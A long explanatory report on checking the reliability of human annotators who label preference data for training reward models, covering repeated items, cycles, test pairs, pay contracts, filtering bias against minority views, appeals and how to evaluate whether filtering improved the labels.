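Cycles are a weaker signal than repeats. An annotator who clicks at random has about a 3% chance of matching their earlier answers on five repeats, and about the same chance of getting through 12 sets of three comparisons without a cycle. But with cycles, annotators never see the same pair twice, so they can't answer from memory, and every comparison supplies a new label. The main obstacle is that most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Projects that ask annotators to rank several responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can't use the check either, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

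Careful annotators sometimes have circular preferences too. An annotator might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is better organised, and C to A because it is much shorter. One cycle is therefore little evidence of carelessness, and the company should count cycles over many prompts.

None of the three checks catches an annotator who always picks the longer response, since length doesn't change between showings. Swapping the order of the responses may catch some annotators who paste their work into a chatbot, because a chatbot may change its answer on close pairs when the order changes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate 530 real participants in an experiment on personalised AI models, and the simulated participants showed stronger position biases than the real ones.

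### Memory and delay

If the repeat comes too soon, annotators may remember their first choice and make it again without rereading. Memory helps someone who reads the first time and skims later to pass the check, and it hides any wavering among careful annotators. It does little to help random clickers, who never read the pair. Memory is therefore a bigger problem for a company that wants to know whether preferences are settled than for one that only wants to find random clickers.

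Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing an annotator at least 20 other items before repeating one, preferably in a different session. For research-grade datasets, they suggest having the same annotators relabel 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks. Twenty items may be too few for a distinctive prompt such as "pretend you are a postgresql server", which an annotator will probably recognise if it reappears the same afternoon.

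After a long delay between showings, an annotator's two labels may differ for reasons other than carelessness, because the annotator may have changed their mind for good reasons or the company may have revised the instructions. The annotator may also leave before the second showing. A careless annotator who stays will have labelled many more pairs by the time the company finds out.

The timing of the repeat also determines which lapses the check can find. If both showings fall in the morning, the check will miss an annotator who tires by late afternoon. Repeating some morning pairs late in the day would reveal the change, but a mismatch doesn't show which label to keep.

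### From consistency to attentiveness

Suppose that careful judgement always gives the same answer, and that an annotator's attention at the second showing doesn't depend on their attention at the first. They then judge the pair carefully both times with probability η². In all other cases at least one of the labels is a coin flip, so the two match half the time:

P(same label) = η² + (1 − η²)/2 = (1 + η²)/2

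An annotator with an attentiveness of 1 is therefore consistent 100% of the time, compared with 82% for an attentiveness of 0.8 and 62.5% for 0.5.

Under these assumptions, repeats are much more efficient than test pairs. The company in the earlier example wants to distinguish annotators who judge 95% of items carefully from those who judge 80% carefully. The first group would give the same answer both times on about 95% of repeats, and the second group on about 82%. The company would need about 57 repeats per person to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, compared with about 220 test pairs at p = 0.95. Repeats do better because each one gives the annotator two chances to lapse, and because we assumed that careful people never contradict themselves.

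Annotators do not always give the same answer when they judge the same pair twice, especially when the responses are close in quality. The next table shows what happens when two careful judgements of the same pair sometimes differ.

| Two careful judgements match | Fully careful | Attentiveness 0.8 | Half-careful | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 82% | 62.5% | 7 |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | 60% | 19 |
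| 80% | 80% | 69% | 57.5% | 43 |
| 70% | 70% | 63% | 55% | 110 |

*Expected consistency, and the approximate number of repeats needed to tell a fully careful annotator from a half-careful one with a 5% risk of error in each direction.*

A careful annotator can score lower on repeat agreement than a less attentive one. Someone who reads every pair but gives the same answer on 80% of repeats scores slightly lower than someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs and is otherwise completely consistent.

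The pass mark has to allow for this. Suppose a company repeats 20 pairs and passes anyone who matches on at least 16. If careful judgements match 90% of the time, the test fails about 4% of fully careful annotators and passes about 5% of half-careful ones. If careful judgements match only 80% of the time, the same test fails 37% of fully careful annotators. Before setting a pass mark, a company should therefore measure how often annotators it already trusts give the same answer twice, on the same kinds of pair and after the same delay.

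Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15–20 repeats per annotator and say this is enough to estimate individual consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If an annotator gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, an exact 95% confidence interval for their true match rate runs from 56% to 94%. Even if annotators always repeated their answer when they judged carefully, that interval would include the match rates expected at an attentiveness of 0.5 and of 0.9. Twenty repeats are enough to identify most random clickers and some half-careful annotators, but little else.

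Repeating items adds little to the cost of annotation. In an example by Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each annotator would then see 100 repeats, enough for a useful estimate of their consistency. An annotator who labels only 100 pairs would see only five repeats at the same rate, so for short-term workers the company must either repeat a much larger share or rely on other checks.

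### Self-consistency compared with expert checking

Liu and colleagues analyse repeats as an alternative to having an expert relabel some of an annotator's work. Their procedure picks ordinary pairs at random, shows them to the annotator a second time and counts the matches. To allow for wavering, they assume that even when annotators pay full attention to a pair, their two labels differ with probability δ/2 (δ is the Greek letter delta). The chance of a match is then

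P(same label) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

The formula from Liu and colleagues contains η where the simple one contains η², because they treat attention as a property of the pair, so an annotator who reads a pair carefully does so both times. An annotator with an attentiveness of 0.8 who never wavers is then consistent 90% of the time instead of 82%. Their formula suits annotators who skip every long response, and the simple one suits those whose attention drifts during the day. Both rank annotators in the same order, but the choice matters if a company wants to estimate attentiveness from a score. An annotator who matches on 82% of repeats has an attentiveness of 0.8 under the simple formula and 0.64 under theirs.

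The earlier formula for agreement with an expert has the same form, but replaces 1 − δ with c, the average of 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2) over the pairs the expert checks. The larger c is, the more information each label provides about attentiveness. Liu and colleagues prove lower bounds on the estimation error that shrink in proportion to 1/(c√n) for expert checks and 1/((1 − δ)√n) for repeats, where n is the number of pairs. Repeats therefore have the smaller bound if 1 − δ is greater than c, meaning that careful annotators agree with themselves more often than they agree with the expert.

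Repeats are very likely more precise than expert checks on close pairs. Suppose both the public and the expert would choose the first response with probability 0.7, so that c is 0.16. If careful annotators match their own earlier label 90% of the time, 1 − δ is 0.8, five times c. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, the company needs about 25 times as many expert checks as repeats for the same precision. On clear pairs with p = 0.95 for both, c is 0.81 and repeats no longer have an advantage.

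Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods using preference probabilities from real datasets. The task was to distinguish fully careful annotators from those with an attentiveness of 0.8 or 0.9. For the expert method, they calculated the smallest error any test could achieve, even given the true preference probability of every pair. For repeats, they calculated an upper limit on the error. Repeats still did better over a wide range of sample sizes, particularly on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are closely matched.

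This comparison favours the expert, which makes the result mathematically impressive, but it is much weaker as evidence about people because nobody labelled anything twice. The preference probabilities came from the datasets or from reward models, but Liu and colleagues chose the values of δ themselves. They argue that δ should be reasonably small for annotators who pay full attention, and in their later analysis of pay they mostly set it to 0.02, which means that careful annotators repeat themselves 99% of the time. That rate is plausible for clear pairs, but we would need to measure it for the close pairs where repeats are supposed to have the greatest advantage. If careful annotators in the example above matched their own labels only 58% of the time, the advantage would vanish.

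Some evidence suggests that people are more consistent than that. In *PRISM-X*, the simulated participants fell far short of a baseline that Kirk and colleagues based on how consistent the real participants were with themselves. In *PARIKSHA*, the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time when the order of the two responses was swapped. Neither result gives a consistency rate for close pairs alone.

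Liu and colleagues describe repeating the item with the responses in the same order, so an annotator who always clicks the first response would get a perfect consistency score. A company that adopts their method should swap the order of the responses the second time.

A good test pair is at least as informative as a repeat. With p = 0.95, a test pair has a coefficient of 0.9 in the same formula, while a repeat has 0.8 if careful labels match 90% of the time. The main advantage of repeats is that a company can use them on any pair, even if nobody can supply an answer key for it.

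### How often people contradict their own ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, both of which contain ratings instead of choices between two responses. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with AI models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). For PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

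Neither project had planned a repeat check, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for items that happened to be similar. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and measured the similarity between lists, with 1 meaning identical. They selected cases where the same person had rated two prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

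Both figures include many differences that a careful annotator should produce. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. So in more than half of the pairs, the annotator gave different scores to different responses, as instructed.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them the two prompts differed in how harmful they were. In one of these four, the first prompt asked how a named school records its pupils' grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps. People who rated the second as clearly more harmful gave the answer the researchers expected, but they still count towards the 35.7%. This applies to 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, going by the classification in the paper's appendix.

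The three remaining pairs are a fairer test, because the researchers judged that both prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for these prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron control while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. People may still have had good reason to rate the two wordings differently. On average, they rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so many evidently didn't regard the two as equivalent.

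Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own candidate pairs. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%, but it is close to the 54.9% they found in a much wider search of about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Those pairs are probably mostly different responses to the same prompt. PRISM showed up to four models' responses at the start of each of its 8,011 conversations, and these alone could supply about 48,000 such pairs.

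### Forty-four identical repeats

The best evidence in the study comes from 44 of the 136 PRISM cases, in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and assigned it to one of four categories:

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | 36.5 points | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
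| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misunderstands the task or doesn't read | 4 | 31.0 points | A response that only repeats the question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

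*Classification of the 44 identical repeats by Ghafouri and colleagues.*

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, fell into the first category, while none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories capture something real, but a strong link was almost inevitable because they had assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. They acknowledge that the classification is an interpretation and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

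The sample is also smaller than it looks. Three ratings of one greeting by one person make three pairs, so that person probably accounts for three of the 44 cases. The 44 cases prove that large contradictions happen, but because the researchers selected only cases with a large difference, we can't calculate how often people rated an identical response the same way twice.

Some of the repeats may come from a single turn of one conversation. In every turn after the first, PRISM showed two responses from the same model to the same message, and a model sometimes generates the same text twice. In one of the 44 cases, a participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing money. A model is more likely to have produced that reply twice in one turn than two separate conversations are to have matched word for word. If so, the participant had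 two identical texts on the screen and scored them 50 points apart, which looks more like carelessness with a slider than a preference that changed over time.

### Inconsistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent people rate harm differently. This time they measured consistency without repeated items. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping the same person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's ratings.

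People whose inconsistency was below the median rated prompts as more harmful than the rest did, by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. The correlation between a person's inconsistency ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive rather than adding neutral noise.

A less troubling explanation could account for at least part of the correlation: the scale stops at 100, so strict raters will often look more consistent than lenient ones. The prompts within a theme are not equally harmful, so a discerning person should rate them differently. Suppose one person gives 100 to all five prompts about self-harm, and another gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The first has a higher average and no variation within the theme, but the second may have read more closely.

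The study's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took their majority view. The appendix instead reports that, compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. It also gives no figure for a random half of the annotators. Verdicts on prompts near the middle of the scale can change whenever the panel changes, so without that comparison we can't tell how many of the changes are related to inconsistency.

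The researchers tested whether age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures predicted inconsistency in 97 annotators, and found only small effects. In their model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation that these traits left unexplained, and differences between people for only about a ninth. A company therefore can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting certain kinds of people. The result also suggests that an annotator's inconsistency on one topic poorly predicts their inconsistency on another, so repeats should cover the full range of their work.

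### Carelessness or no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies are not simply due to inattention, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and who are consistent on unambiguous items. They add that inconsistency depends on wording and content, which random inattention would not explain.

The paper gives no separate figures for the annotators who passed, so the first part of the reply is hard to assess. Quite careless annotators can also pass a check. In the earlier example with ten test pairs and a pass mark of eight, 45% of half-careful annotators passed. Inattention could also explain the link with content, since people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about politics. Inattention and missing preferences probably both contribute, but the study doesn't show how much each does.

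A label that would change on a second showing provides little useful training signal, whatever the reason for the change. The reason matters a great deal when judging the annotator, who is at fault only if they didn't read the pair.

A company can partly separate carelessness from the lack of a settled preference by repeating both clear and close pairs. Suppose two careful judgements match 98% of the time on clear pairs and 60% on close ones. An annotator who judges carefully half the time and guesses otherwise will be consistent on about 62% of clear pairs and 53% of close ones. Because carelessness lowers consistency by 36 points on clear pairs and only about seven on close ones, low consistency on clear pairs suggests carelessness. An annotator who is consistent on clear pairs but not on close ones more likely has no settled preference on the close ones.

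Grouping the results by pair also helps. If most annotators contradict themselves on the same pair, the pair is the likely cause, and the company can drop it or rewrite the question. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest offering an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. An annotator who has misunderstood "helpful" will apply the same wrong standard both times and pass every repeat, swap and cycle check, as will one who deliberately and consistently chooses the wrong answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this limit and recommend interviewing some annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Test pairs would reveal the deliberate errors, but they would reveal the misunderstanding only if it led to a wrong answer on a very clear pair.

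## Acting on a failed check

An annotator who fails a check may have clicked through the batch, misread the instructions, had bad luck, or given a good answer to an item whose key is wrong. The company often can't tell which at first, so it should start with measures that do little harm if the annotator turns out to be careful.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Harm if the annotator was careful |
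|---|---|---|
| Review the item's key | A single failure, especially on an item that trusted annotators also fail | A few minutes of staff time |
| Give feedback | One or two failures on items with sound keys | The annotator learns what a test item looks like |
| Retrain | Several failures of the same kind, such as ignoring the prompt | Lost time |
| Relabel the batch | Several failures close together | The company pays twice for good labels |
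| Down-weight the annotator's labels | A middling score over many items | Their judgement counts for less |
| Withhold a bonus | A score below a pass mark that the company announced in advance | Lost pay |
| Remove the annotator | Failure on two separate sets of fresh items, after feedback | Lost income, and the company loses a good annotator |

*Responses to a failed check, from the mildest to the most severe.*

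The company should review the key first, because a wrong key affects everyone who sees the item. If most trusted annotators contradict a key, it is probably wrong, and the company should recalculate the scores of everyone who failed the item.

Annotators need a new test after retraining, and each extra attempt makes them more likely to pass at least once. A half-careful annotator has a 45% chance of getting at least eight out of ten test pairs right on one attempt, but an 83% chance of doing so at least once in three. The company should therefore use fresh pairs each time and add the scores together rather than keeping only the best.

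Down-weighting suits annotators who are neither clearly careful nor clearly careless. When several people label the same clear pair, the company can give each vote a weight of ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share of test pairs that the annotator gets right. An annotator who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.9, a half-careful one (72.5%) has a weight of 1.0, and a random clicker has a weight of 0. Dawid–Skene estimation weights votes in much the same way. If only one person labels each pair, the company can instead give that person's labels less influence in training.

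### An annotator who fails the tests but agrees with colleagues

Suppose Dana gets six of ten test pairs right, and the pass mark is eight. With p = 0.95, a fully careful annotator scores six or less on only about one test in 1,000, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But on 40 ordinary pairs that are as clear as the test pairs, Dana makes the same choice as a colleague 36 times, while a half-careful annotator would match careful colleagues on only about 28.

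Staff start with the four test pairs Dana missed. They find that most of the trusted annotators also contradicted the key on two of them, and after rereading those pairs, staff agree with the annotators. Without these two pairs, Dana has six right out of eight. If one annotator in ten is half-careful and the rest are fully careful, that score alone would leave a 40% chance that she is half-careful. The 36 matches reduce this to under 1%. The company should clear her and correct the two keys.

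This conclusion depends on her colleagues making mistakes independently of her. Suppose instead that all ten keys are right, and that the shorter response is better in all four pairs she missed. Dana and her colleagues may share a habit of picking the longer response, which would explain both results. The company can test this by giving the whole group new pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better. If most of the annotators fail, the cause is probably the guidelines or the training, and removing Dana alone would leave the same fault in her colleagues' labels.

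She may also have pasted the ordinary pairs into the same AI tool as her colleagues. Asking her to explain a few of her choices in a live conversation would help settle that.

### Checks and exclusion rules in practice

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators in five countries through a data-labelling platform. All annotators went through training, and the project also used attention tests. Annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons in the final dataset, and human auditors checked these explanations.

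These checks suit a project that set out to record differences in taste, because passing them doesn't require agreeing with anyone. One of the paper's examples is a message from a user struggling with a loss. An annotator who prefers a religious reply can explain that choice as well as one who prefers a secular reply. Written explanations take time, though, and they favour people who write easily. An annotator can also have a chatbot write them.

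Zhang and colleagues also paid by the hour, from $28 to $90 depending on education and country. Hourly pay gives annotators less reason to rush than payment per item, but Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that a contractor may still set productivity quotas.

Exclusion rules differ widely between projects. The appendix of *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) summarises the quality controls of several older datasets. One team removed all work from anyone below 70% accuracy, and another excluded anyone who missed one of two control items.

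Rules for excluding annotators who fail checks can differ widely in how often they exclude careful people. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes using three instructed checks in every 30 posts and excluding anyone who failed two of them. If a careful annotator mistakenly fails 5% of checks, this rule excludes them 0.7% of the time, while a rule that requires four passes out of four would exclude them 18.5% of the time.

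### When nearly half of the annotators fail

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, had 3,500 people in China rate the realism of face-swapped videos from 1 to 5. This is not a preference task, but it shows how many people a strict rule can affect. Each person rated 40 videos, including five checkers, which were either real footage with an expected score of 5 or very poor fakes with an expected score of 1. Anyone who was more than one point off on any checker had to retake the introductory lecture and redo the whole session until they passed. This happened to 1,547 people (44.2%).

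Peng and colleagues attribute the high failure rate to the difficulty of the task and people's unfamiliarity with deepfakes, and say it implies that the quality control was necessary. The rate alone can't show whether the work was poor or the check too strict. Someone who rates at random passes all five checkers only about 1% of the time. But if everyone were careful and had an 11% chance of missing each checker, 44% would fail. If careful people missed 5% of checkers, about 28% of the annotators would have to be rating at random for 44% to fail.

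The number of checks each person missed would help to distinguish random raters from careful raters who failed. A random rater misses three of the five checks on average, while most careful raters who fail miss only one.

The answer keys are also less certain than they look. Annotators rated how real each video looked, and Peng and colleagues note that people may mistake a heavily compressed real video for a fake. Only 120 of the 1,520 videos were real, so a careful annotator who expected fakes could reasonably have given a real one a 3.

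Other results fit the explanation that many people were unfamiliar with the task. Those who knew more about deepfakes mistook fewer of them for real videos, while age, gender and education made no significant difference. People who worked faster were also fooled less often, so a company should be wary of treating speed as a sign of carelessness.

People's ratings of the same video varied less after the repeated sessions. For a video with an average score of 3, the fitted variance fell from 1.0 to 0.72. More careful work could explain the drop, but so could a second lecture that taught people to use the scale in the same way.

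### Feedback, warnings and bonuses

Much of the evidence on feedback comes from tasks with objectively right answers. In the 2021 face-labelling experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, workers with visible gold saw which faces they had missed, which boxes matched no face and how well the other boxes fitted after each test image. The researchers warned these workers that poor results would bar them from future tasks, but didn't block anyone at this stage.

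Since the same workers received both feedback and a warning, the experiment can't show which produced their gain of about two points in accuracy. For another group, the researchers replaced the warning with a bonus of $0.08 or $0.22 per image for staying above an accuracy threshold. This group's accuracy was 74.7%, not significantly different from the warned group's 75.5%.

Another bonus scheme guaranteed workers only $0.04 per image and made the rest of their pay depend on how many faces they labelled correctly. Their accuracy was 59.5%, about 14 points below the group with ordinary pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers were unwilling to do extra work without guaranteed payment. A company that introduces a bonus should therefore add it to normal pay rather than make part of normal pay conditional.

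Feedback is riskier in preference annotation than in tasks involving faces. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the choice of training examples biased workers' later answers. If a company's feedback always concerns unsafe responses, for instance, annotators may begin to favour refusals on harmless prompts too. Feedback is safer when it covers only faults that annotators can verify themselves, such as a contradiction or a response to the wrong prompt.

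Visible gold also lets workers report faulty answer keys, because they know which items were tests. But they can then recognise those items, and Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that browser plug-ins may let workers alert each other to them.

### All-or-nothing and proportional pay

Liu and colleagues analyse two ways of linking pay to a check. An all-or-nothing contract adds a fixed bonus to the base wage of anyone who reaches the pass mark. A proportional contract pays a little more for each item passed. They compare both with an ideal case in which the company can observe an annotator's attentiveness directly. The shortfall is how much less the company gains, after wages, in practice than in the ideal case.

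The shortfall exists because annotators dislike risk. Even a careful annotator can lose money through bad luck, so the company must offer higher average pay to make the job worth taking. Checking more items reduces the role of luck. With proportional pay, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items checked. With an all-or-nothing bonus, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), because annotators aim just above the pass mark, where luck still matters.

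| Items checked (n) | All-or-nothing bonus | Proportional pay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 42% | 25% |
| 400 | 18% | 6% |

*Shortfall as a percentage of its size at 25 items under the same contract, calculated from the two rates.*

Quadrupling the number of items therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little over two-fifths with an all-or-nothing bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can beat the 1/n rate. But these rates apply to long tests and leave out constant factors, so they don't show which contract is better for a test of, say, 30 items.

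The type of check also affects how many are needed. If a company uses proportional pay and wants annotators to judge 95% of items carefully, 100 test pairs with p = 0.95 are worth about 200 repeats on which careful labels match 90% of the time, or more than 11,000 expert checks on pairs where both the expert and the public have p = 0.7.

The results rest on several assumptions:

- Annotators are risk-averse, and each further increase in care costs them at least as much effort as the last.
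- They can choose any level of attentiveness between 0 and 1.
- Pay stays within fixed limits, and the results on different items are independent.
- The company knows enough about annotators' preferences to predict how they will respond to a contract.

If annotators don't mind risk, proportional pay achieves the ideal result with any number of items. If they can choose only between a few levels of effort, an all-or-nothing bonus approaches the ideal result exponentially as the number of items grows, faster than proportional pay does.

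The choice of effort levels affects which contract is better. Suppose an annotator earns £10 for getting at least 26 of 30 test pairs right, with p = 0.95. Dropping from full care to half care costs them £9.28 on average, but dropping to 90% care costs only £1.35. A contract that pays £1.37 per right answer, with a lower base wage to compensate, has the same penalty for half care but a larger one, £1.86, for 90% care, so it discourages small lapses better. However, a fully careful annotator's pay varies slightly more under this contract, with a standard deviation of £1.64 instead of £1.25. If the company only fears that annotators will halve their effort, the £10 bonus is at least as good.

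### How checks can remove minority views

Some projects remove annotators for disagreeing with the majority, even on subjective questions. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), which describes a dataset of emotions in news headlines, identified unreliable annotators by how often each one agreed with the majority. Other projects discard the items that annotators disagree on. For *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), participants rated the quality of explanations. The researchers excluded inattentive participants, then dropped every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25. Ratings of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5 would exceed this limit, although they may reflect two reasonable opinions.

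Suppose all annotators are careful, but 80% belong to a group that prefers the first response in a certain kind of pair 90% of the time, while the other 20% prefer it 30% of the time. Overall, the first response wins 78% of comparisons. The company then removes everyone who matches the majority choice on fewer than 18 of 30 such pairs. This removes nearly all of the smaller group and almost no one else, so the first response now wins 90% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead in a reward model's scores grows from 1.3 points to 2.2. In the simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues, 18.6% of harm verdicts changed, which suggests that filtering can also affect real results, though the cause there is unclear.

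Test pairs can avoid most of this harm if their answers don't depend on values. If both groups match the key 95% of the time, a ten-pair test with a pass mark of eight removes about 1.2% of each, and the first response still wins 78%. But small differences between the groups can greatly change who is removed. If the smaller group matches the key only 85% of the time, the test removes 18% of its members, about 15 times the rate in the larger group. The difference need not come from values, since people who work in a second language may miss a subtle contradiction however carefully they read.

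It can also be hard to tell whether a key depends on values. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which people judged how offensive tweets were. Each batch of 40 questions contained one instructed check, two repeats and two tweets that the researchers had already labelled, one as inoffensive and one as highly offensive. They expected no disagreement about these two tweets. They dropped every batch with two or more wrong answers, which removed 12% of the data. Someone who disagreed about both tweets would lose the batch, even if they passed the other three checks. The company can prevent this by dropping a batch only if at least one of the failed checks doesn't depend on opinion.

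Another approach is to choose items on which different groups already agree. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took its hidden checks from posts that all earlier annotators, across all countries, had labelled the same way. This is better than relying on the researchers' own judgement, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone agrees. If 5% of people see a post differently, 25 annotators will still be unanimous 28% of the time. The study also kept only annotators who passed every check, and it updated the hidden checks along the way. If the new checks were chosen using only labels from annotators who had passed, people with unusual views had no say in choosing them.

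Using a reward model to select test pairs may introduce a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues found that the English responses of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of the people they surveyed, and leaned strongly towards secular values and self-expression. Reward models may not have this bias, but a company that uses one this way should have people with different values review the answer keys.

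A company can also track which groups of annotators its checks remove most often. With 100 annotators in each group, failure rates of 1.2% and 18% would mean about one failure in one group and 18 in the other, a difference that is easy to notice. The company should keep the removed labels so that it can compare how often each response is preferred before and after filtering.

### Appeals and unpaid work

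False alarms are most serious when annotators who fail a check aren't paid. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claims to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a data-labelling platform. The user accuses others of trying to cheat and then complaining that they had lost their place and their pay. This is one person's view of other people's cases, and we can't tell from it how many of them had cheated.

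Repeated work can also go unpaid. Most people in the *DREAM* project needed up to 50 seconds per video, so a session of 40 took them up to about half an hour. If a company with the same rule paid only for accepted sessions, someone who passed on the second attempt would earn half the intended hourly rate. *QA-Align* (2021), in which workers matched equivalent statements in different texts, was fairer. Workers first did a trap task to show that they could do the work, then three practice rounds with detailed feedback, and the researchers paid them for their training time. A company can likewise pay for a batch that fails a check and still leave it out of the training data. It loses some money to careless annotators, but careful annotators still get paid when a check fails them by mistake.

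An appeal lets annotators challenge a failure before they lose work. The company has to show them the items they failed, so it can no longer use those items as hidden tests. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer key or the annotator's choice then judges each pair again. If the reviewer disagrees with the key, the failure doesn't count.

Appeals can help a lot when careless annotators are rare, even if reviewers make mistakes. In the earlier example with 20 half-careful annotators among 1,000, the test flagged about 11 of them and about 11 careful ones. Suppose everyone flagged appeals, and the reviewers clear 80% of the careful annotators and, by mistake, 20% of the half-careful ones. About nine half-careful annotators and two careful ones remain flagged, so the half-careful annotators now make up about 80% of those flagged, up from about half.

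Annotators who have little time, write less confidently in the company's language or expect to lose may leave without appealing. The company should therefore also review a random sample of removals that nobody has challenged.

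## Judging whether the checks improved the labels and the trained model

A company that has tested and removed annotators knows how many failed its checks, but not whether its data improved. The easiest figure to report is agreement between annotators before and after filtering, but higher agreement is weak evidence that the labels are better. In the earlier example of a minority with different tastes, removing the minority raises agreement between two annotators from 66% to 82%, although nobody was careless. Agreement would also rise if more annotators began using the same chatbot.

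### A fair test of a quality-control scheme

The company first sets aside some ordinary pairs, say 5,000, and has several experienced annotators from outside the scheme label each one independently. None of these pairs is used as a test pair. The set should include close pairs, since clear ones would mostly measure what the test pairs already have.

The company then trains the same kind of model on different versions of its data and counts how often each model picks the response that the panel preferred.

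| Compare the filtered labels with | To find out |
|---|---|
| All the labels, including those from flagged annotators | Whether removing labels helped |
| A random subset of the same size | Whether the checks chose labels better than chance |
| The labels that the same money buys without checks | Whether the scheme was worth its cost |

The random subset is necessary because filtering changes the amount of data as well as its quality. To make the subset comparable, the company should remove whole annotators, as the checks do, but choose them at random and keep the same mix of prompts. It can skip the random subset if the filtered labels give better results than the full set, as they did in Cai and Li's simulations, because the improvement then came despite having less data.

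The first two comparisons can't show whether the tests made people more careful, since everyone took the same tests. To measure that, the company has to assign new annotators at random to work with or without tests and compare each group's ordinary labels with the panel's. The group without tests also supplies the labels for the last row of the table.

Detecting a small difference between two models takes many pairs. Suppose the models disagree on 550 of the 5,000 pairs, and the model trained on filtered labels is right on 300 of these and the other on 250. The first model's accuracy is then one percentage point higher. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. With 500 pairs, the same gain would be a split of about 30 to 25, which could easily be chance. Results also vary between training runs, so the company should train each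 version several times.

Errors in the panel's labels make real gains look smaller. If a third of these labels were wrong at random, a true gain of three points would look like a gain of one.

To count misses and false alarms, the company needs annotators it already knows to be careful or careless. For false alarms, it can mix trusted annotators into the ordinary workforce and see how many the checks flag. For misses, it can copy a trusted annotator's answers, including those to test pairs, replace half of them with random choices and see whether the copy passes. It should also make copies that always choose the first response or the longer one. Otherwise it will only learn how well the checks catch the kind of carelessness they were designed for.

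A single benchmark is a poor substitute for this work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, did not consistently bring gains on newer benchmarks. Someone should also read a sample of the data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by manual inspection, months after the release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

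### Whether a pass predicts good work elsewhere

In the Prolific experiment with 90 annotators, those who passed two real test pairs scored 11 points higher on other items than those who failed. This is direct evidence that passing indicates better annotation, but it comes from a small group and very clear pairs.

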